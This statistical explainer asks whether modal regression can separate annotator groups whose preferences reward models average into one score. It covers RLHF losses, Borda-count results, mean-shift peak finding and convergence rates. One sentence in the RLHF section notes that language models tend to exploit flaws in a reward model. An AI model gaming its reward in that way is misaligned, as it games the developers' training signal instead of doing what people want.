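# Can mode-seeking regression recover groups of annotators that reward models average away?

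## What are a conditional mode, a reward model and an annotator group?

Modal regression is a family of statistical methods that estimate the peaks of a distribution, the values around which observations cluster, instead of its average. A reward model scores an AI system's responses to prompts. Developers fit it to judgments from annotators, the people who rate or compare responses, and then train the AI system to earn high scores. When groups of annotators disagree with each other, a single score per response blends their preferences, and a method that finds several peaks seems like a way to separate them.

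### Mean and modes

Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question bluntly, without caveats, and a large crowd of annotators rates the answer from 1 to 5. Sixty per cent of them like bluntness and give ratings near 4.5. The other 40% want caveats and give ratings near 1.5. Within each group the ratings follow a normal curve with standard deviation 0.5. (The curve runs a little past 5, and real annotators mostly give whole numbers. The example ignores both.)

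The average rating is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.3, but only about 1.6% of the ratings fall within a quarter of a point of it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the same proportions, 60% for direct responses and 40% for nuanced caveats, to argue that averaging serves an "average user" who may not exist.

Write x for the prompt, y for the response and s for the rating. The conditional law p(s | x, y) is the probability distribution of the rating once the prompt and response are fixed. In the example it is

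p(s | x, y) = 0.6 · N(s; 4.5, 0.5²) + 0.4 · N(s; 1.5, 0.5²),

where N(s; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v. Its average, 3.3, is the conditional mean, which ordinary regression estimates. A conditional mode is a local peak of the same curve. Chen, Genovese and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric Modal Regression*, define the set of all such peaks by two conditions on the slope and the curvature. In the notation used here,

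M(x, y) = { s : ∂p/∂s = 0 and ∂²p/∂s² < 0 }.

The curve must be flat at s and bend downwards there, which rules out the valley near 3. For the blunt answer, M(x, y) contains two numbers, 1.5 and 4.5.

The global mode is the highest peak. Here it is 4.5, where the density is about 0.48, compared with 0.32 at 1.5. *The modal age of Statistics* (2018) treats both the global mode and the full set of local peaks as possible targets of modal regression. Recovering both groups requires the full set, because a method that returns only the global mode gives 4.5 and misses the other 40% of annotators. If the share of annotators who prefer bluntness falls from 60% to 45%, the global mode jumps from 4.5 to 1.5, while the mean moves from 3.3 to 2.85.

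### How developers build and use a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that made reward models standard. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, describe it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses. They then collect human judgments of the model's outputs and fit a reward model r(x, y) to them. Finally they adjust the language model so that it maximises

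E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the language model's distribution over responses, π₀ is that distribution before the final stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much π differs from π₀. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the language model tends to exploit flaws in the reward model.

The exact solution to this objective is the π that multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales. The annotators' judgments of a response therefore affect the language model only through the single number r(x, y). If τ = 1 and both groups would score a bland answer 3.3, a reward model fitted to the first group alone would raise the blunt answer's odds relative to the bland one by a factor of about 3.3. One fitted to the second group alone would cut them to a sixth. The blended score of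 3.3 leaves the odds unchanged, which matches neither group's preferences.

The usual reward model can output only one number for each response. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often build one by passing a language model's internal representation at the last token of the response through a small linear layer with a single output. Some methods, most famously direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the judgments directly. Liu and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation still relies on a single underlying utility for each response.

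### Ratings and comparison labels

The judgments come in two forms. A rating is a number that an annotator gives to one response. The standard loss for ratings is squared error,

(r(x, y) − s)²,

averaged over the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimises it is the conditional mean, so 3.3 for the blunt answer.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia trained reward models this way for *HelpSteer2*. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. When their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, the team brought in two more annotators and kept the three closest annotations. It then removed the roughly 10% of samples on which the annotators still differed by more than two points, though it acknowledged that such gaps can reflect individual preferences.

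Data cleaning can erase a second peak before anyone fits a model, and that procedure would nearly always do so for the blunt answer. Three annotators drawn from both groups will usually differ by more than two points, which brings in the extra pair. Any five people from two groups include at least three from the same group, so the three closest ratings will nearly always come from one group. The ratings kept would be near 4.5 about 68% of the time and near 1.5 otherwise.

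A comparison label records which of two responses an annotator preferred. The standard model for it is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 82%. Developers fit r by maximising the log-likelihood of the observed choices. If y₁ is the response the annotator chose, that means minimising

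−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

averaged over the pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Most preference tuning still uses this loss, according to the RLHF textbook.

Numerical ratings and pairwise preferences are both still in use. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same responses. They compared models trained with the two losses using RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A model trained with squared error on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%. Bradley-Terry variants trained from scratch scored between 91.5% and 92.7%. The best model, at 94.1%, started from the regression model and continued training with a Bradley-Terry loss. The two formats also carry somewhat different information. When two responses had the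 same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes numerical supervision as common in current reward learning, with human ratings as one source, though some developers turn numbers into pairs before training.

### Annotator groups and the mixture

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, define a "human type" as a group of people who share the same reward model, and give each type its own Bradley-Terry model. From here on, an annotator group likewise means a set of annotators who share roughly the same reward function. Because that function covers every prompt and response, two people who both rate the blunt medical answer 4.5 belong to the same group only if they also roughly agree about all the others.

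With K groups, let wₖ be the share of annotators in group k and rₖ its reward function. The population's ratings then follow a mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of several component distributions with given weights:

p(s | x, y) = w₁ p₁(s | x, y) + … + w_K p_K(s | x, y).

For the blunt answer K = 2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the components are the two normal curves. Comparison labels mix in the same way:

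P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Σₖ wₖ σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)).

If annotators compare the blunt answer with one that everybody scores 3, and one rating point equals one unit of reward, the first group picks the blunt answer 82% of the time and the second group 18%, which makes 56% for the whole crowd. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of mixture of groups for rankings of several responses, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters.

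Annotators can differ without forming groups. Some are more careless than others, and a common model, which Liu and colleagues review, multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor for each annotator. A low factor makes an annotator's choices more random but does not change how the reward ranks the responses. Reward functions may also vary continuously across the population, as Sun, Xu and Wei allow, in which case any division into K groups is an approximation.

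The plain Bradley-Terry model can describe annotators who differ, but only in a particular way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions. Every response has one true utility. A randomly drawn annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and always picks the response with the larger sum. The difference between the two biases is drawn independently for every comparison from a logistic distribution. That distribution has a single peak, whereas two opposed groups would produce two. Real people's biases are also unlikely to be independent across comparisons, since someone who dislikes bluntness on one prompt will probably dislike it on the next. The Bradley-Terry formula also follows if annotators share one utility and the randomness is in their choices, so a good fit is weak evidence about whether,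 or how, people differ.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

One aim is to detect disagreement, especially persistent disagreement, which is the variation between annotators in their stable preferences. It excludes one annotator's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, measure it for comparison labels by coding the two choices as +1 and −1, taking each annotator type's average answer to a question, and computing the variance of those averages across types. This variance is about 0.39 when the blunt answer is compared with the response that everybody scores 3. The analogous figure for the ratings is 2.16, out of a total variance of 2.41. A large value shows that people differ, but not that they form two groups, since a population spread evenly along a line can have the same variance as two tight clusters.

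Modal regression instead finds the peaks of the ratings, giving a set of numbers for each prompt and response. Chen and colleagues also use the peaks to cluster observations. Each observation is moved uphill on the estimated density until it reaches a peak, and those that reach the same peak form a cluster. For the blunt answer, the dividing line falls just below 3, and the procedure would put about 99.9% of the ratings in the right group, but it would be sorting only the ratings of that one response.

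Recovering annotator groups also requires finding each group's members and a reward function for each group that holds across prompts. Suppose the chatbot tells a joke, and the joke's ratings also split into a high and a low peak. To recover groups, one has to know whether the same people liked the blunt answer and the joke. MoPLEx comes close, since Li and colleagues try to find both the cluster behind each ranking and a model for each cluster. But they assign rankings to clusters, and a cluster in their data may represent a criterion such as truthfulness instead of a set of people.

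Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty with varied annotators. They ask whether the goal should be an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person or some robust aggregate. They also ask when such targets are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely. In the setting considered here, annotators belong to K groups with weights w₁, …, w_K and reward functions r₁, …, r_K, and nobody observes any of these directly. Developers have ratings or comparison labels, which may be anonymous or linked to the annotators who gave them. For modal regression, the question is whether the conditional modes of those labels, known exactly at every input, determine the number of groups, their weights, their reward functions and who belongs to which. If they determine only some of these, which ones, and from what kind of data?

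## What do ordinary reward models average?

The case for modal regression relies on the assumption that ordinary reward models estimate a mean. This is true of models fitted to ratings with squared error. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparison labels averages choice probabilities instead of rewards, and the two averages can rank the same responses differently.

### Ratings: the mean across groups

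*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's group. The paper proves that squared-error regression converges to each response's average reward across the hidden contexts.

The argument is short. Let mₖ be the average rating that group k gives a response, and let m̄ = w₁m₁ + … + w_K m_K. The expected loss of a score r for that response is

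E[(r − s)²] = (r − m̄)² + Var(s).

Only the first term depends on r, so the best score is m̄, which is 3.3 for the blunt medical answer. The variance includes the gap between the groups. Training cannot reduce this variance, and the fitted model does not record it.

Each group's weight is its share of the ratings, not of the annotators. A group that makes up 40% of the annotators but supplies 60% of the ratings has a weight of 60%. The mean also depends on how people use the scale. If the second group rated the blunt answer 1 instead of 1.5, the mean would drop by 0.2, even if the group disliked the answer no more than before.

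### Comparison labels: the mean of choice probabilities

The probability p(a, b) that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response a to response b is the weighted average of the groups' Bradley-Terry probabilities.

As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the preference information in such data consists of these probabilities, one for each pair and prompt. The expected Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is

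−p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

With only two responses, the loss is minimized when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = p(a, b). The groups' rewards therefore affect the fit only after the logistic function compresses them into the range from 0 to 1.

The crowd prefers the blunt answer 56% of the time over the response that everybody scores 3, and a Bradley-Terry model turns that preference into a lead of about 0.26. This is close to the average lead of 0.3 because both groups feel equally strongly.

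*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the average reward and a Bradley-Terry model favor different responses. Nine in ten annotators mildly prefer the second response, valuing it at 1 and the first at 0.5. The remaining tenth find the second response offensive and value it at −10, but also value the first at 0.5. The second response's average reward is 0.6 lower, yet it wins 56% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns it a reward about 0.24 higher. If the offended annotators valued it at −100, its average reward would fall by another 9 points, but its win rate would hardly change because they already reject it almost every time.

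### Why the ranking follows Borda count

With three or more responses, one set of scores has to fit every pair at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For n responses it is

B(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b), with p(a, a) = ½.

This is the probability that a beats a response picked at random.

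The proof uses the fact that the loss has zero slope at its minimum. Differentiating with respect to r(a) and setting the result to zero gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b) = n · B(a).

So at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove the same equality in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Let S(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)), which is the same increasing function for every response. Then n · B(a) = S(r(a)), so a response with a higher score always has a higher Borda count.

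The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that each response's score can take any value, and that pairs are drawn uniformly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates it for alternatives drawn from any distribution, with B(a) as the probability that a beats a draw from that distribution. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the ranking may no longer match if some pairs are compared more often than others in an irregular pattern. S then has different weights for different responses, and the last step of the proof fails.

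Borda count can contradict both the mean and the majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and 0 to the rest. Response b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. Annotators always choose the response they value more. The average rewards are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a beats each rival 60% of the time. But b beats c 90% of the time, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, compared with 0.57 for a and 0.33 for c. The Bradley-Terry model ranks b first. Its fitted scores imply that a beats b 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

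### Borda count as an average of percentiles

Another result in the same paper makes the difference from the mean easier to see. For annotators who always choose the response they value more,

B(a) = E_z[ F_z(u(a, z)) ].

Here z is a randomly drawn annotator and u(a, z) is that annotator's reward for a. F_z(t) is the share of all responses that the annotator values below t, counting ties as half. The average reward is E_z[u(a, z)]. Both formulas average over annotators, but Borda count first converts each reward into a percentile of that annotator's own ranking. If annotators choose with logistic noise, the Borda formula still holds with F_z(t) replaced by a smoother curve, the average of σ(t − u(b, z)) over the responses b.

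A percentile cannot exceed 1, however much someone loves a response. When an annotator's rewards follow a roughly normal curve, F_z is S-shaped, so very high or very low rewards count for less than they do in the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would slightly rather read something else, but the information is very valuable to the low-income minority. Mentioning the grant has the higher average reward but the lower Borda count. They add that the mean also has a drawback, because it can favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

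Borda count and average reward give the same ranking if annotators' deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, provided a mild technical requirement also holds. A deviation here is the gap between an annotator's reward for a response and the average reward for that response.

Annotator groups break that condition. Someone who likes bluntness has a positive gap on the blunt medical answer and probably on other blunt answers too, so the gaps are not independent. Their distribution also varies between responses, because they are all zero on the response that everybody scores 3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict can occur when there are groups but doesn't have to.

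### Three groups and three summaries

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three equally large groups of annotators who judge summaries by length. The Borda counts below are calculated from the groups' rewards, first for annotators who choose with Bradley-Terry noise and then for annotators who never err.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
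| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count, noisy choices | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Borda count, error-free choices | 0.444 | 0.611 | 0.444 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. No group strongly favours them, but groups A and C prefer them to short summaries, and groups B and C prefer them to long ones. Group A loses a lot when it gets a medium summary instead of a long one, but the Borda count records this as one lost comparison.

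With noisy choices, medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival, and its fitted score is only 0.013 higher. A language model trained on this reward with τ = 1 would barely change its behaviour, though a system that always picks the top-scored response would always pick medium. With error-free choices, medium wins two-thirds of its comparisons, and its lead grows to 0.69. So the learned reward also depends on how consistent the annotators are, even when their preferences stay the same.

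### The ranking depends on which alternatives annotators see

Borda count scores a response against the alternatives in the dataset, so changing the alternatives can change the ranking. More data of the same kind does not remove this dependence. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley-Terry model fails to match the true choice probabilities, some other sampling distribution over the same responses gives different score differences.

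A small change in how often responses are sampled can reverse their ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the second ranks above the first. At 4%, the first ranks above the second, even though their average rewards are still 4.5 and 5.

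To see how often this could happen with real opinions, the team used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by party leaning, estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it, and calculated Borda counts. Changing how often each option serves as an alternative could alter the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. In half of those cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from uniform was enough.

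The team searched for the smallest change that would alter the ranking, so these figures show how often it can change rather than how often it would in ordinary data collection. They also report that Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking on most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The two methods differed on a question about whether people would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, while Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group.

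An experiment with a language model also suggests a moderate effect. Shirali and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, and relabelled them with three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one mid-length. An ordinary reward model built on Llama-3-8B agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three groups agreed on reached 93.9%. Some of that gain may come from cleaner labels, since a choice shared by three groups is less noisy than one person's.

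### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not a Bradley-Terry model

In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two options' scores. The log-odds of choosing c over a must therefore equal the log-odds of b over a plus those of c over b. Pooling groups averages their probabilities, and because log-odds are not a linear function of probability, the pooled log-odds generally do not add up this way.

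Shirali and colleagues prove this with two equally large groups whose rewards for three responses are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). The pooled log-odds are 1.00 for the second response over the first, 1.42 for the third over the second, and 2.40 for the third over the first. No three scores can produce all of these numbers, because the first two would have to add up to the third. They add up to 2.42, so the mismatch is only 0.02.

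A Bradley-Terry model's predictions can differ from the pooled preferences it is fitted to. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each have a consistent ranking of three responses. When their preferences are pooled, the first response is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability two-thirds. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the three responses equal scores, so it predicts a probability of one-half for every pair.

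However, the size of the misfit does not measure how much groups disagree. In the summary example with noisy choices, the three groups have sharply different rewards, but a single Bradley-Terry model with a score of 0.013 for the medium summary and 0 for the other two reproduces all three pooled probabilities exactly.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when the fit is imperfect, training converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with more weight on pairs that annotators compare more often. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when choices carry little information, this amounts to a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, which drops any circular pattern.

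Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on synthetic data with 16 items. They built two sets of choice probabilities with the same closest Bradley-Terry model, which matched the first set exactly but not the second. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near that model's scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data brings the scores closer to the best single compromise, but it can't remove the error caused by choice probabilities that the model cannot express.

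They also give a condition under which a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, which is that the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt. Pooling groups of annotators tends to break this independence even if it holds within each group. When a blunt response wins, the annotator probably likes bluntness, so the losing response is more likely to have been cautious.

### A richer reward model does not remove the conflict

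To examine whether a larger network can capture what a simple one misses, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's internal representation treats different responses as identical. Agreement cost arises when no assignment of one score per response can match the pooled preferences among the responses the model still distinguishes.

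In the same two-thirds cycle, a coarse representation that merges the first and third responses has to give each an even chance of being preferred, although annotators prefer the third response two-thirds of the time. A finer representation that separates all three responses exposes the whole cycle, which no scores can fit. On synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed.

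Dong and colleagues also found that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The rise at finer levels probably reflects imperfect fitting. A finer representation that contains a coarser one can always reproduce its scores, so the best possible fit cannot get worse as detail increases. The split does not depend on this finding, and it means that extra capacity cannot make one score per response represent two opposed preferences.

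### What each loss discards

Squared error reduces a distribution of ratings to its mean, but the data still contain the full distribution. If annotators rated the short summary close to their true rewards, a third of the ratings would cluster near 4 and the others near 0. A model trained with a mode-seeking loss would have to recover both ratings and the share of annotators at each, instead of predicting the mean rating of 1.33.

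With comparison labels, most of the information loss happens before any model is fitted. The label for a given pair has only two possible values, so its distribution is fully described by one number, p(a, b). That number does not show how strongly each group prefers its answer. If every annotator valued the blunt answer 0.26 above its rival, the labels for that pair would show the same 56% as the divided crowd. Bradley-Terry training then discards only the part of these pairwise probabilities that no set of scores can match. Another loss function could combine the probabilities differently, or fit a range of scores to each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do with distributional preference learning. A mode-seeking method would have to find groups that do not appear as separate peaks in the labels for any one pair.

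## How does modal regression find several conditional modes?

Modal regression refers to two families of methods, only one of which returns more than one peak per input. Both need numerical labels such as ratings, because comparison labels take only two values.

### One mode or the whole set

The single-mode family assumes that the conditional density has one highest peak and models its position directly. Lee's method of 1989 makes that position a linear function of the input:

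Mode(s | x) = β₀ + βᵀx.

Here s is still the rating, but x now stands for the whole input, prompt and response together, coded as a list of d numbers. Finn and Horta (2024) point out in *Convolution Mode Regression* that Lee also assumed symmetric noise with the same spread at every input, which makes the mode equal to the mean. Later methods, including Yao and Li (2014), dropped those assumptions. But the function they maximise can have several local maxima, so the estimate depends on where the search starts.

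Yao and Xiang (2016), in *Nonparametric and Varying Coefficient Modal Regression*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and met the same difficulty. They advise starting the search from several values and keeping the best result. For the blunt medical answer, some searches would end near 4.5 and others near 1.5, and anyone following this advice would discard the one near 1.5.

Finding only the highest peak suits this family's purpose, which is to resist outliers. A few ratings that are far off barely move that peak, but they do move the mean. Sasaki, Sakai and Kanamori (2019), in *Robust modal regression with direct log-density derivative estimation*, call the approach unimodal regression and fit it with neural networks. Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Nonparametric modal regression based on orthogonal series estimation*, still assume a single mode.

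The other family estimates every local peak. In 1992, David Scott proposed finding the peaks from an estimate of the density. Einbeck and Tutz introduced a fast algorithm in *Modelling beyond Regression Functions* and applied it to traffic on a Californian freeway. At a flow of 1,400 vehicles per lane per hour, their estimate has peaks at about 59 miles per hour, for free-moving traffic, and about 33, for congestion. Chen and colleagues later worked out how quickly such estimates approach the true peaks.

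### From a density estimate to its peaks

The target is again the mode set M(x), the ratings at which the conditional density p(s | x) is flat and bends downwards. That density is the joint density p(x, s) divided by p(x). Since p(x) does not change with s, both densities peak at the same ratings, and an estimate of the joint density is enough. Given n data points (Xᵢ, Sᵢ), the kernel density estimator is

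p̂(x, s) = 1/(n h₁ᵈ h₂) · Σᵢ K(‖x − Xᵢ‖/h₁) · K((s − Sᵢ)/h₂).

The kernel K is a smooth symmetric bump, usually a normal curve. The estimator puts one bump on every data point and averages them. The bandwidth h₁ sets the bumps' width across inputs, and h₂ sets their width along the rating scale. The estimated mode set M̂(x) contains the values of s at which p̂ peaks for a given x.

Most responses have too few ratings to show peaks on their own. HelpSteer2, for example, started with about three per response. The factor containing h₁ therefore lets the estimate use ratings from other inputs, with less weight the more those inputs differ from x.

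No general formula gives the peaks of p̂. For a normal kernel, however, setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

s = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) Sᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ(s), with wᵢ(s) = K(‖x − Xᵢ‖/h₁) · K((s − Sᵢ)/h₂).

So a peak is equal to the weighted average of the ratings around it. Because s appears on both sides, Einbeck and Tutz solve the equation by repetition. Chen and colleagues call the procedure partial mean-shift, since only the rating moves:

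1. Choose an input x and several starting ratings.
2. Weight every data point by how close its input is to x and how close its rating is to the current position.
3. Move to the weighted average of the ratings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the position stops changing, then record it.
5. Treat end points that coincide as one peak, and go on to the next input.

Suppose five annotators rate the blunt answer 1.2, 1.8, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.8, and h₂ is 0.5. All five ratings have the same input, so the input factor cancels. The constant in the normal curve also cancels. Each rating's weight is then exp(−u²/2), where u is its distance from the current position of the search, divided by 0.5. One search starts at 2.5 and the other at 3.5.

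| Rating | Weight at 2.5 | Weight at 1.77 | Weight at 3.5 | Weight at 4.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.034 | 0.521 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.375 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 4.2 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.981 |
| 4.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.921 |
| 4.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.604 |
| New position | 1.77 | 1.59 | 4.30 | 4.45 |

The first move from 2.5 goes to (1.2 × 0.034 + 1.8 × 0.375 + 4.2 × 0.003) / (0.034 + 0.375 + 0.003), or about 1.77. The second move reaches 1.59, and further moves settle at 1.50. The other search goes from 3.5 to 4.30 to 4.45 and settles at 4.50. The valley between the peaks is at about 2.97, and any search that starts below it ends at the 1.50 peak.

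The searches always converge. *On the Convergence of the Mean Shift Algorithm in the One-Dimensional Space* (2014) proves that each one moves in a single direction within a bounded range. This applies to partial mean-shift, which is one-dimensional because the input stays fixed. According to *Convergence Analysis of Mean Shift* (2023), mean shift with a normal kernel converges for any bandwidth and any number of dimensions. A search that starts exactly at a valley would stay there, but this hardly matters in practice.

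Missing a peak is a more realistic danger, because each search finds only one peak. If the data have at most two peaks, Einbeck and Tutz start one search at the lowest observation and one at the highest. For data with more peaks, they recommend using more starting points than seem necessary. Their searches nearly always converged after about 30 steps.

They also assign each peak a probability, which is the area under the estimated density between the valleys on either side. In the five-rating example, the lower peak gets 40% and the upper one 60%. On the freeway at a flow of 1,400, congestion gets 7.7% and free-moving traffic gets 92.3%.

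### How a peak can vanish

As the input changes gradually, each peak traces out a curve, or a surface if the input has several dimensions. Chen and colleagues call these curves and surfaces modal manifolds. The jth manifold is the graph of a function mⱼ(x), defined wherever that peak exists, with slope

∇mⱼ(x) = −(∂²p/∂x∂s) / (∂²p/∂s²), evaluated at s = mⱼ(x).

The denominator is the peak's curvature, so the same change in the density's slope moves a flat peak further than a sharp one.

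A manifold can end without touching another one. Suppose a developer rewrites the blunt answer in small steps, adding caveats, so that the second group's average rating rises from 1.5 while the first group's stays at 4.5. The lower peak moves to higher ratings too. When the second group's average reaches about 3.3, the lower peak has flattened into a ledge at about 3.5, and it disappears with the next caveat. The upper peak is then at about 4.45, nearly a point away.

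The two groups still exist in the same proportions, but the density now has one peak. Even before the lower peak vanishes, the area attached to it is a poor estimate of the second group's share. That area falls to about 30% just before the peak vanishes, although the group supplies 40% of the ratings.

Similarly, the two freeway branches merge at a flow of 1,620, and the probability attached to the congested branch rises sharply until it equals that of the other branch. This happens because both searches reach the same peak, and Einbeck and Tutz warn against reading it as a sudden rise in congestion.

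To prove their results, Chen and colleagues rule such cases out with a condition on curvature. There must be a constant λ > 0 such that

|∂²p(x, s)/∂s²| > λ wherever ∂p(x, s)/∂s = 0.

The condition fails at the ledge because the slope and the curvature are both zero there. It also fails where two manifolds cross or merge. In effect, the number of peaks has to stay the same across the whole range of inputs studied. If annotator groups agree about some responses and split over others, the condition would be violated somewhere between the two, though the theory could still apply to a narrower range of inputs on either side of that point.

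### What the theory assumes about the data

The data points must be independent draws from one joint distribution of inputs and ratings. When one person rates many responses, those ratings are not independent, at least if nobody records who gave them.

The convergence results require the inputs to lie in a bounded region and the joint density to have four continuous, bounded derivatives. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 have no density. As the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks, the estimator will eventually show a separate peak at every rating that anyone uses, however many groups there are. A wider bandwidth can hide these peaks, but then the convergence results no longer apply.

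The peaks must form a finite number of smooth manifolds that satisfy the curvature condition. This condition applies to the joint density, so it also requires enough data near every input under study. If a kind of response is rare, even a sharp peak in its ratings may be too flat in the joint density to satisfy it.

The remaining conditions are on the estimator's kernel and bandwidth. The kernel must be smooth and symmetric, with well-behaved first and second derivatives. The normal curve meets these requirements. The bandwidth h must shrink towards zero as n grows, but slowly enough that n h^(d+5) / log n goes to infinity. If h shrinks too fast, the estimated curvature is too noisy to tell peaks from valleys.

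The listed conditions don't require the ratings within a group to follow a normal curve, or even require groups to exist, because the theory concerns peaks regardless of what produced them.

### The error rate and the number of dimensions

Chen and colleagues measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets of peaks. This is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If the true peaks are 1.5 and 4.5 and the estimate contains only 4.5, the error is 3, regardless of how many annotators are at the missing peak.

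With one bandwidth h for both inputs and ratings, the error at a fixed input is

O(h²) + O_P(√(1/(n h^(d+3)))).

O(h²) means a quantity that shrinks at least as fast as h², up to a constant factor. O_P is the equivalent for random quantities. The first term is the bias from blurring the density, and the second is sampling noise.

The powers of h come from how errors in the estimated slope displace a peak. The true density has zero slope at its peak, so any slope the estimate has there is an error, and it shifts the estimated peak by roughly that slope divided by the curvature. About n h^(d+1) data points fall within one bandwidth of the peak, so the estimated height has a variance of order 1/(n h^(d+1)). Differentiating the estimate to get its slope divides this variance by h², and the square root of the result is the second term.

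A wide bandwidth increases the bias and a narrow one increases the noise. The best compromise makes the two terms equal:

h² = n^(−1/2) · h^(−(d+3)/2), so h^((d+7)/2) = n^(−1/2), and h = n^(−1/(d+7)).

The error is then of order h² = n^(−2/(d+7)). For a single input, Yao and Xiang used separate bandwidths for the input and the ratings. The optimal bandwidths also shrink as n^(−1/8), so separating them does not improve the exponent.

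To halve the error, the sample must grow by a factor of 2^((d+7)/2):

| Input dimensions d | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one response, many ratings) | n^(−2/7) | 11 times as much |
| 1 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 10 | n^(−2/17) | about 360 times |
| 100 | n^(−2/107) | about 10¹⁶ times |

Text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With that many dimensions, no realistic amount of annotation would make the general method accurate.

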